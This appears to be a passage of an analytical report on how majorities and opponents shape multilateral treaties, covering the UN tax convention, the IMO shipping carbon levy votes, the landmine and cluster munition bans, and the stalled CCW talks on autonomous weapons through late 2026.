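In August 2026 delegates worked for the first time from a full draft convention, which had 26 articles, according to Auz's report for a campaign group, *From principles to plumbing*. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) describes that session as a shift from high-level commitments to bargaining line by line. The dispute over voting also returned. According to Pinner's *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions* (2026), the African Group now wants decisions under the treaty to be made by simple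 majority once it is in force. A sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November. taz's interview with the Kenyan lawyer Lyla Latif, *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*, gives September 2027 as the date for the Assembly's vote on the convention.

The developing countries that back the convention have more than enough votes to adopt it by simple majority, but it is less clear whether it will work without the United States. Ryding argues that American companies will have to follow local rules wherever they do business. This is right for a tax that one country collects on sales within its borders, but less convincing for the protocol on preventing and resolving tax disputes. When two countries tax the same profit, they have to agree on which one gives way, and for many multinationals one of the two is the United States. Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* reports that some experts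 fear a "tax jungle", in which countries of the South apply one set of rules and those of the North another.

### Pressure on a majority: the shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, regulates pollution from ships through a treaty called MARPOL. The IMO's 176 member states usually work by consensus, but they can adopt amendments to MARPOL by a two-thirds majority vote. In 2025 they considered a large amendment called the "net-zero framework". It would have required ships to cut the emissions intensity of their fuel from 2028, or buy "remedial units" for what they emitted above the limit. The money would have gone into a fund for cleaner shipping and for poorer countries.

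In April 2025, IMO members voted 63 to 16 to approve the text of a global shipping carbon tax for adoption later that year. The 63 included China, India, Japan and the whole European Union, and the 16 were oil producers, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. The United States had pulled out of the meeting and urged others to reject the plan, but its absence changed very little.

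In October, when the members met to adopt the framework, the United States changed tactics and threatened tariffs and sanctions against governments that supported it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* also lists port charges and mentions growing reports of bullying. Trump denounced the framework as a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*.

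Opponents also tried to change the procedure. MARPOL amendments normally take effect by tacit acceptance, meaning they enter into force unless enough parties object. The United States and Saudi Arabia pushed for explicit acceptance instead, according to gCaptain's sources. LISCR's *MEPC ES 2 meeting summary*, from the company that runs Liberia's ship register, gives the thresholds for both. Under the tacit procedure, an amendment fails if a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, formally reject it. Under the explicit procedure, two-thirds of the parties, with half the tonnage between them, must formally accept it. Many governments are slow to send in any notice at all, so requiring explicit acceptance makes it much harder for an amendment to enter into force.

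The members never decided that point. On the last day, 17 October, Brazil asked for a roll-call vote on adoption. According to Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*, the outcome was uncertain, and opponents were close to the third they needed to defeat the plan. Saudi Arabia then took up Singapore's idea and moved to adjourn for a year. The chair called an immediate vote on that motion, which passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

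With 106 governments voting yes or no, opponents needed only 36 votes to block adoption. Adjourning required 54, according to Riviera Maritime Media's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Opponents still chose to seek adjournment, and won it with 57 votes. If Herbert Engineering's estimate is right, some twenty of those 57 governments were willing to delay the framework but not ready to vote it down. Voting for delay was an easier way to avoid American retaliation, since a government could still say it supported the goal. The Saudi delegation helped by presenting the motion as a chance to "take a pause and choose unity".

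The American threats can't explain the whole shift. China moved away from the framework between April and October, and fear of port charges is unlikely to be the only reason. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the European Union and abstained. Still, the members had approved the plan by almost four to one six months earlier, and the American campaign was the most obvious change since then. It also affected small and poor countries most, and they were least able to resist.

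After the vote, the IMO (2025) said that its members would keep working towards consensus. For much of 2026 this looked possible. At a spring meeting, 55 countries spoke in support of the framework and 51 spoke for reopening or weakening it, according to Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. The IMO announced in a headline that its committee was "back on track". Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the text came through another round in September largely intact.

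The supporters had recovered the lead, but 55 out of 106 is a bare majority, and adoption would have needed two-thirds, or 71. In November a working group ended without an agreed text, after several delegations argued that MARPOL's rules on air pollution could not cover compulsory payments. When the committee met in London on 30 November, the organisers dropped the day they had set aside for the adoption vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The agency's head, Arsenio Dominguez, had said he wanted to avoid another divisive vote. He also warned that members would have to recirculate any substantial changes for six months, as Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) reported.

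The members left on 4 December without adopting anything, but they approved an outline for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the framework's two tiers of emission targets with a single tier, which would split into two later, and leaves the targets themselves blank. Shipowners could also comply by investing in green projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the common fund. This option builds on a proposal from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. No carbon price can now start before 2029.

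The compromise has not ended the opposition. Washington still rejects any global carbon levy and wants a voluntary scheme, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. The outline would need approval in April 2027 and adoption that October (Arab News, *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*), and Carbon Brief sees no guarantee of a majority even for this weaker version. The compromise has also lost some goodwill on the other side, where Tonga recorded its "fundamental concern" with parts of the text and Tuvalu has threatened to take the matter to international courts.

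### What each tactic did to the text and to support

| Talks | What the main opponents did | Text | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Boycotted | The majority wrote the outright ban it wanted | 122 votes, none from a nuclear-armed state |
| Arms trade, 2006–2013 | The US joined in return for a consensus rule | Concessions to exporters | 154 votes, including the US, which never ratified |
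| Cybercrime, 2019–2024 | Stayed, with enough votes to block | Fewer offences and more safeguards | Adoption without a vote, but no US signature |
| Tax, since 2023 | The US left; other critics stayed | Softer provisions in some areas | No government followed the US out |
| Shipping, since 2025 | The US made threats; Saudi Arabia moved for delay | A weaker outline as the basis for talks | A majority for approval became a majority for delay |

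Opponents who attended got the most changes with the least effort, as long as the voting rule gave them some power to block. In the cybercrime talks they had a third of the votes, and in the arms trade talks a single objection was enough to block. In the tax talks, the critics cannot block the convention itself, so they depend on the majority wanting to keep them on board. Judging by the softer draft, the majority does seem to want that. The United States got concessions on arms and cybercrime but stayed out of both treaties. The changes did help win over other doubters, including the European governments that signed the cybercrime treaty in Hanoi.

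A government that boycotts negotiations gives up its influence over the text and, if only votes cast count, makes it easier for the majority to win. The nuclear-armed states may not have minded, since they could ignore a ban they had not joined. Walking out of the tax talks and the April 2025 shipping meeting achieved little for the United States because too few others left with it.

The American threats affected votes more than attendance or absence did, but conditions in the shipping case were unusually favourable to them. The vote was public, so Washington could see who defied it. The sponsors needed a two-thirds majority and had few votes to spare. The United States also had a strong motive, because under MARPOL port states apply the rules to visiting ships even if the ships' own governments haven't accepted them. American shipowners and importers would therefore have paid even if Washington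 had refused to be bound, whereas a major power has much less reason to threaten anyone over a treaty it can safely ignore.

The tax convention would also cost American companies money without American consent. Its supporters need only a simple majority to adopt it, so they can lose far more votes than the shipping coalition could. But each government must still ratify the convention and then apply it to American firms, and tariff threats could deter governments at either step.

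## How do states negotiate a treaty outside the UN?

Critics of the cybercrime and tax conventions could weaken the drafts because every UN member was entitled to take part. Governments that want more control over who negotiates can set up their own process outside the UN, since international law lets states conclude treaties wherever they like. Canada and its partners banned antipersonnel landmines this way in 1997, in what became known as the Ottawa Process. Norway led a similar effort, the Oslo Process, which in 2008 banned cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

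### How a stand-alone process works

A core group of states does the work that officials would do at the UN. It sets the dates, hosts the conferences, writes the drafts and lobbies other governments. On the landmine treaty, Canada worked with Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. On the cluster munitions treaty, Norway worked with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. Nobody elects a core group, so it helps to have members from several regions who can each approach their neighbours.

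States join by endorsing an entry declaration, a short political text in which they promise to negotiate a particular kind of treaty by a particular date. Any government may endorse it. One that refuses can observe the final negotiations but not vote. By then the participants have agreed that there should be a treaty, so a delegate who argues for voluntary guidelines instead is going back on their government's promise.

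The core group also controls the text. According to Human Rights Watch, the Oslo Process avoided the square brackets common in UN drafts by working from a single text, which the core group revised after each conference. A government that wanted different wording had to persuade the core group or win enough support for an amendment at the end.

Winning that support was hard because both final conferences required a two-thirds majority for substantive changes. In June 1997, 97 states signed the declaration required to join the last round of landmine talks. If all of them had voted for or against an amendment, it would have needed 65 votes to pass, and 33 opponents could have blocked it. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, describes the voting rule in both processes as a safety net, since delegates still aimed for consensus.

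The host governments pay for the conferences, and donors help delegations that could not otherwise afford to come. The UN still plays a part. Its development programme helped run Norway's sponsorship fund, and its mine clearance specialists advised the negotiators. Both treaties name the UN Secretary-General as depositary, the official who keeps the original text, receives ratifications and notifies the other states. The Secretary-General also collects the parties' reports and convenes their meetings, so the treaties operate day to day much like those negotiated at the UN.

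### The Ottawa Process, 1996–1997

By the early 1990s, landmines were killing and maiming civilians in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia long after the fighting had moved on. The CCW had a weak protocol on mines, and in 1993 France asked for a conference to review it. The parties met in Vienna in September and October 1995, failed to agree, and tried again in Geneva in January and April 1996. On 3 May they adopted a revised protocol by consensus. It restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called the new limits "woefully inadequate".

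The parties could perhaps have voted. According to Rosert, the UN's legal office advised in 1995 that they could choose another procedure, because their practice of deciding by consensus dated from a 1980 conference that had failed to agree on a voting rule. They still kept to consensus. At the closing session, Canada announced a meeting for governments that wanted a ban.

The Canadian meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, with 75 states present. Even there, a treaty was not the obvious next step. The Austrian diplomat Werner Ehrlich had brought a draft treaty, but the European Union blocked its distribution. The Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, also thought the draft premature and feared that it would distract from practical work. Governments accepted a political declaration at the last moment, and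 could agree on a plan of action only if it was issued in the chairman's name.

The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting everyone back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria would write the draft. Nobody had voted for this timetable, and governments that disliked it had no procedure for blocking it. In December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, with 115 co-sponsors, that urged states to conclude a ban as soon as possible. It gave the effort political backing without creating a UN negotiation.

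Opponents tried to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could block it. The White House announced in January 1997 that it would seek negotiations there, and Britain proposed a negotiating mandate the same month. Hungary, Japan and the Netherlands also made proposals. None of the proposals won consensus, and some EU governments that opposed an immediate ban blocked the Dutch proposal. The main alternative to the Ottawa Process had therefore failed, and France and Britain joined the process that spring.

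Meanwhile, the core group kept to its schedule. In February, 111 governments met in Vienna to comment on Austria's draft, and in April, 121 met in Bonn to discuss verification. They met again in Johannesburg in May. In late June, 156 states met in Brussels, and 97 of them signed the declaration that gave them a vote in the final negotiations. They also made Austria's third draft the basis for the talks and adopted the two-thirds rule.

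The negotiators met in Oslo on 1 September and adopted the treaty on 18 September. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and gives parties four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear mined land. In December, 121 states signed it in Ottawa, fourteen months after Axworthy's challenge.

### What the United States asked for, and why it was refused

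The United States joined the process on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright sent other foreign ministers five conditions for a possible American signature:

| What Washington wanted | What accepting it would have meant |
|---|---|
| An exception for South Korea | A total ban with a permitted location |
| A narrower definition of an antipersonnel mine | The United States could keep antipersonnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines |
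| A higher entry-into-force threshold, or the right to defer some duties for nine years | Either a long wait for the treaty or a long wait for compliance |
| Stronger verification | More intrusive checks than most participants had accepted in Bonn |
| A right to withdraw when supreme national interests were at stake | Parties could have left when they most wanted to use mines |

Some of this was reasonable. American commanders saw mines as part of South Korea's defence against a much larger army, and stronger verification would have improved the treaty. But the exception would have been hard to limit to Korea, because other governments with dangerous borders could have asked for the same. The definition would have let the United States keep a weapon it owned while other countries destroyed simpler mines.

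The proposed entry-into-force threshold was 60 ratifications, including all five permanent members of the Security Council and at least three-quarters of the historic producers and users. China and Russia have still not joined, so the treaty would not be in force today under that rule. The drafters instead required any 40 ratifications.

The rules made it easy to refuse American changes to the draft, because the United States needed the support of two-thirds of the participants, and most had already promised to negotiate a complete ban. Campaigners also lobbied delegates to reject the changes. On the final day, the American delegation withdrew its proposals for lack of support, and the conference adopted the treaty. A party can withdraw from the treaty, but if it is at war when its notice period ends, it stays bound until the war is over.

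Canada had been more flexible earlier, suggesting a general convention with four separate protocols on production, stockpiling, transfer and use, so that states could accept some prohibitions and not others. The United States rejected this because it still expected to move the talks to the Conference on Disarmament. By September it had less leverage and was asking for exceptions to a nearly finished text.

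### Cluster munitions and the allies of an absent power

Norway copied much of this design ten years later. In 2003 the CCW parties had agreed a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but it did not cover how cluster munitions affect people during an attack. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made this problem more urgent. When several CCW parties opposed negotiations that November, Norway announced on the last day of the review conference that it would start its own negotiations.

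At the first conference, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. More than a hundred took part in later rounds in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. To vote in the final negotiations in Dublin, states had to endorse a second declaration, which accepted the core group's draft as the starting point. The conference adopted the treaty on 30 May 2008, fifteen months after the Oslo meeting.

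The Norwegian process began with a broader commitment, as governments promised in the Oslo declaration to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording let governments join before they had agreed on which weapons it covered, and they settled the definition during the talks. The treaty also requires more help for victims than the landmine ban does, including medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support. Survivors took part throughout, and campaigners had nearly the same access as governments but could not formally propose wording or adopt the text.

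The United States did not join the Oslo Process, but its allies raised one of its concerns there. Like the landmine treaty, the draft banned parties from assisting anyone with a prohibited activity. Britain, Canada, Australia and others regularly fought alongside American forces that still had cluster munitions. An allied officer who helped plan a joint operation or called for air support might have committed a crime if American aircraft then dropped cluster munitions. During the Dublin talks, US officials warned publicly that the treaty could disrupt military cooperation.

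The landmine treaty has no rule for this problem, and several American allies dealt with it in statements when they ratified. They insisted that the cluster munitions treaty include a rule. Its Article 21 allows parties to take part in military operations with non-parties that might use the weapons. A party still may not use cluster munitions, or expressly ask for their use when it alone controls the choice of weapon. In return, parties must encourage non-parties to join and make their best efforts to discourage them from using the weapons.

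Campaigners disliked the article because it could let soldiers help with attacks that their own governments had banned. Parties have since disagreed about what help it permits and whether a party may host another country's stockpile. The allies had good reasons for wanting legal protection, so we can't attribute the article to American pressure alone. But without attending the talks or accepting any obligation, the United States obtained a rule that made joint operations easier. An entry declaration keeps a hostile government from voting, but its allies may still share its concerns.

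### Has the Santa Marta conference led to treaty talks?

Some governments hope to use a similar approach for fossil fuels. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, and the 2025 conference in Brazil ended with a text that did not mention fossil fuels. Colombia and the Netherlands responded by hosting a separate conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, from 24 to 29 April 2026. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Transitioning away from fossil fuels conference concludes with 5 key deliverables* (2026), 57 countries took part, accounting for about 30 per cent of the world's energy demand and 20 per cent of its supply.

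The countries at the talks in Colombia included large fossil fuel producers such as Australia, Brazil, Canada, Nigeria and Norway. The United States, China, India and Russia were absent, which suited the hosts. Colombia's environment minister, Irene Vélez Torres, did not want "boycotters or climate denialists at the table", according to Common Dreams' *'Leaving the US Behind,' 50+ Nations Gather in Colombia* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nations urged to 'go further' as fossil fuel exit talks wrap up* reported that many delegations were relieved not to need consensus among nearly 200 countries.

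However, the hosts wanted an open discussion without pressure to reach binding agreements or accept deadlines, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). Participants set up a scientific panel, a coordination group and three working groups, and planned a second conference. Amnesty International (2026) noted that they had negotiated no political outcome. The Santa Marta conference had willing hosts and a selected membership, as the weapons talks did, but no promise to negotiate a treaty, no draft and no deadline for finishing one.

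A smaller group of countries does want a treaty. The campaign group Fossil Fuel Treaty counts 30 countries in *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, all from the global South, so they cannot include the Netherlands or Ireland. Ireland will host the next conference with Tuvalu in July 2027, and the campaign's page *COP31* presents that conference as a chance to advance a formal negotiating mandate. As of late November 2026, the process had not led to treaty talks.

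Colombia withdrew that autumn, after a new president took office in August and promised to expand oil and gas production. Any process that depends on a few committed governments faces this risk, which is another reason for short deadlines. The case for negotiating outside the UN grew stronger, however, when the UN climate conference in Türkiye ended on 22 November without an overall agreement, after the European Union and others rejected a draft that omitted fossil fuels, as Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) reported. A similar failure prompted Norway to act in 2006, but Norway already had partners who wanted a ban, whereas many of the Santa Marta governments have so far offered voluntary national plans. AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) cites a count of 23 countries that had announced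 such national or regional plans or intended to write them.

### Choosing between the UN and a stand-alone process

| | General Assembly mandate | Stand-alone process |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | A majority vote | An invitation from willing governments |
| From launch to adopted text | Nuclear ban: under 7 months; cybercrime: 5 years | Landmines: under 12 months; cluster munitions: 15 months from the first conference |
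| Who pays | All UN members | Hosts and donors |
| Which states can vote | Any UN member that attends | Those that endorse the declaration |
| Access for campaigners | Depends on the mandate and can exclude closed meetings | Nearly equal to that of states in both weapons processes |

Once it had a mandate, the nuclear ban conference finished faster than either stand-alone process, but its sponsors had spent four years working toward that mandate. Canada issued its challenge five months after one CCW review ended, and Norway held its first conference three months after another. A core group therefore saves time mainly at the start, because it doesn't have to assemble a majority at the UN.

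A stand-alone process needs at least one government that can afford to host conferences and help pay for poorer delegations to travel, so a coalition of small states may prefer the General Assembly even if negotiating there takes longer.

Every UN member can join talks that the General Assembly convenes, even if it opposes their purpose. A stand-alone process admits only governments that accept its purpose, but it has given campaigners and survivors better access. At the nuclear ban conference, which the Assembly convened, negotiators kept both campaigners and the Red Cross out of the closed meetings on the final text. Rosert argues that opponents who hear the case for a ban year after year may gradually change their behaviour, and that this influence fades if supporters leave the shared forum and meet only one another. She would rather the CCW adopted a two-thirds rule and kept everyone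 together. Governments that stay outside a stand-alone process often say its selective membership is unfair.

A treaty has the same legal force whichever route states choose. The landmine and cluster munitions bans have been widely accepted, which gives little support to some governments' worry that a treaty made outside the UN will carry less political weight. The General Assembly welcomed the landmine ban within days of its signing, with 142 votes in favour. In late 2022 the ban had 164 parties and the CCW had 126, according to Human Rights Watch, while the cluster munitions treaty had 110. These totals give every state equal weight, though, and the United States, Russia and China are parties to the CCW but to neither ban.

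### Why producers and users could join the weapons bans

Both bans gained members that had made, stored or used the weapons. Human Rights Watch reported that over half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. Taking part did not oblige them to join the treaty, and in 2022 the group still counted 47 non-parties with stockpiles. But enough of them joined that the treaty required real changes from its members.

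This was possible partly because so many states owned mines. Mines are cheap and simple, and more than fifty countries had produced them. No small group of governments controlled the supply, so a coalition without the largest military powers could still include many states that had mines to give up. Countries with contaminated land, such as Laos and Lebanon, also had an immediate interest in clearance and help for victims.

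Many armies could also bear to lose the banned weapons. The landmine treaty did not ban anti-vehicle mines or weapons that a soldier sets off by hand. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy enough, aims at a single target and can disable itself, so Germany could join and still keep an artillery shell that carries two sensor-guided submunitions. Britain, which had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, went to Dublin hoping to keep some of its stock but gave it all up before the talks ended. Article 21 made this easier by allowing British forces to keep fighting alongside Americans.

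The nuclear ban had no comparable members. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and each considers them central to its security, so a coalition of willing states could not include any of them.

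## Why have majorities not started treaty talks on autonomous weapons?

Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 took their treaty efforts outside the CCW after a review conference failed to produce the talks they wanted. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons were in the same position on 21 November 2026, when another CCW review conference ended in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Weeks earlier, 163 states had voted in a UN committee for negotiations, much wider support than Canada or Norway had at the start. Yet no group of governments has convened a treaty conference, at the UN or anywhere else.

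*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments disagree about the wording of such definitions, which determines how much of an army's equipment a treaty would affect. India, Japan and Singapore want to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack, because a looser definition might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would make the definition too narrow. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on the word "lethal". Most others would drop it, because a treaty limited to lethal weapons might not cover those that only injure people or destroy buildings.

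### Twelve years of discussion in Geneva

The CCW parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. In 2017 a formal group of governmental experts took over, which decides by consensus. By 2019 the group had agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. It could not agree on whether states needed new law.

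In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to draw up "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, introduced a "rolling text" that he updated as the talks went on. Much of the debate concerned a two-tier approach, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that no one could use without breaking the laws of war, and restrict the rest.

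The experts made some progress on human control. In 2025 most governments accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to Bruun and colleagues. But they disagreed about its legal effect. Austria and Pakistan thought the laws of war already implicitly required such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance for complying with the law.

That September, Brazil read out a statement from 42 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the following August, more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, were ready to do so, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty.

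The experts finished their work in September 2026, when all 128 parties agreed on a text, as Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported. The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Even so, the major military powers had accepted the text as a list of elements. Supporters still needed a decision to turn it into a treaty.

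### What the General Assembly voted for

Austria and a changing group of partners had meanwhile taken the subject to the General Assembly, where no single state could block it. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Main request | Negotiating mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views | No |
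| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Two days of informal consultations in New York | No |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | That CCW parties complete the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | No |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | Count not available | Negotiations on an instrument | No, only a call to negotiate |

The committee and plenary vote counts differ mainly because different delegations attend. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the rise from 161 to 166 yes votes in 2024 to five governments, including Botswana and Grenada, that voted yes in the plenary.

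The 163 votes of October 2026 should be treated with the same care, because Hürriyet Daily News (2026) attributes them to the General Assembly, while a Red Cross statement in the Turkish outlet Anews places them in the First Committee. The plenary voted on disarmament texts on 3 December, when it adopted a Japanese resolution on nuclear weapons (Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*). The plenary's count on autonomous weapons could differ from the committee's by a dozen votes, as it did in 2023.

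The opposition has been small, but its membership has changed. In 2023 the committee's five opponents were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted in favour that year and the next. In 2025 it voted against, as did Israel, which had abstained in 2024. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the new administration in Washington. By October 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained in 2023 and in the 2025 plenary, and did not vote against in 2026.

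The United States was supportive in the early years, but its delegate said in 2023 that it did not want a "parallel process" that would undermine the CCW. Russia went further and opposed any legally binding instrument. Its delegate argued that existing law was enough, that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators, and that the CCW group had the advantage of including the states developing the technology.

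The sponsors took these objections seriously when they drafted their resolutions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), the 2024 resolution contained no negotiating mandate because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. The sponsors could probably have outvoted them, so they must have thought that American support, or at least tolerance, mattered more than a mandate.

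Alexander Kmentt, who led Austria's disarmament work, said the expert group should move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible (Klare 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). He wanted the General Assembly to add momentum, and he regretted that the final text allowed only two days of consultations.

Those consultations took place in May 2025, and 96 states attended. Stop Killer Robots had welcomed them in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) as the first talks on the subject to include all states. Delegates could also discuss police use of autonomous weapons and the danger of armed groups acquiring them, which get less attention in the CCW because its talks focus on the laws of war. The next resolution did not continue the consultations. Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)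 that the resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without saying where or how.

Supporters of a treaty probably have enough votes for a mandate to negotiate one. The votes of the 163 states that supported the 2026 text would have been enough to convene a conference, even with every other UN member opposed. Some of those states would surely have hesitated, because calling for negotiations in the CCW is easier than starting them in New York over American objections. The coalition's count of 130 countries that support a binding treaty is a better guide. That is more than the 113 votes that passed the nuclear ban mandate, and just over two-thirds of the UN's 193 members.

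### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). When the review conference opened on 16 November 2026, he could only ask them to start negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations (Texas Public Radio, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate for a new CCW protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

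The conference stalled before it reached the proposal. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, much as it had held up the expert group's agenda in 2022. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gave this account in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). He said the parties met informally all week and never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not carry out the conference's regular review of how states apply the Convention. He added that many delegations also saw the EU as disruptive because it spoke often about Ukraine and much less about Gaza.

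The parties reached a compromise overnight, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Rauf said that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and that the parties had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, not "negotiate" one.

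| Mandate agreed | Years covered | The experts' task |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | 2024–2026 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | 2027–2028 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The disputed verb may matter less than the kind of document requested. In 2019 the General Assembly told its cybercrime committee to "elaborate" a convention, and the committee produced a treaty. The CCW parties, by contrast, have asked their experts for an instrument without specifying whether it should be legally binding, so the experts could finish on time and deliver a voluntary code. The experts must also work by consensus, so any party can block the text, its legal status or both.

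Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She told Anews and other media that the parties now had a deadline and had not ruled out a binding treaty. She admitted that Guterres had wanted more, and she regretted that the procedural dispute had prevented a review of the Convention. The Red Cross thought states had missed an opportunity and should still find a way to act on the 163 votes.

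Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said that states had put off the decision for two more years, Texas Public Radio reported. The mandates partly support Nakamitsu's view, because they have moved from possible measures to elements and now to an instrument. However, those two steps took five years, and the new mandate does not address the main disagreement.

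### Can a majority of CCW parties call a conference?

The CCW has a procedure for starting negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8(2), any party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, must then ask all parties whether they want a conference. If a majority agrees, he must promptly convene one and invite every state, including those outside the CCW. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots recommended using this procedure if the review conference failed, and said a majority would be 65 of the 128 parties.

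On paper, the supporters have that majority with one vote to spare. The coalition counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. But the 2025 statement that began this count referred to negotiations within the CCW and left the legal form open. A government could have endorsed it and still refuse to help launch a conference that the United States and Russia opposed. Silence does not count as agreement, so if two of the 66 declined or did not answer the Secretary-General's letter, the supporters would need to recruit others.

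Opponents could argue that the article does not apply because autonomy is a feature that many weapons can have, not a category of weapon. That argument would be awkward for governments that have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for twelve years and agreed to continue.

The greater legal difficulty is adopting a protocol once it has been negotiated. Under Article 8(2)(b), a conference may agree on additional protocols "which shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980. If "in the same manner" means by consensus, one state could still block the protocol.

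Practice since 1980 supports this reading. The parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on unexploded weapons in 2003, both by consensus. Under the law of treaties, how parties consistently apply a provision can help establish its meaning. The article's wording, that a conference "may agree" on protocols, also fits consensus a little better than voting, though diplomats use the phrase for both.

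The phrase can also mean that a conference of states should adopt the protocol under its own rules, as happened in 1980. The 1980 conference never made consensus a rule, which the UN's lawyers relied on in 1995, so the usual two-thirds vote could apply. "Manner" cannot refer to how a protocol takes effect, because Article 8 covers that separately and requires only twenty states to consent.

The second reading is more persuasive, because it is hard to see how a consensus rule could bind a conference that never adopted one. No court is likely to settle the question in advance, so the delegates would have to settle it when they adopted their rules of procedure, and Russia would probably contest the result. If the majority won, it could adopt a protocol by a two-thirds vote.

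If the majority lost, or gave way to keep the major powers involved, the talks could be even easier to block than those in the CCW. Article 8 lets all states at the conference participate fully, whether or not they belong to the Convention. North Korea is not a CCW party and cannot block the expert group, but it could attend an Article 8 conference and object there.

Supporters willing to outvote the United States and Russia could avoid this legal argument by going to the General Assembly, where nobody disputes that members can vote. Article 8 would still have advantages, because it takes only 65 governments to start and would produce a CCW protocol that current parties could later join without entering a separate treaty system.

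### A warning from 1991

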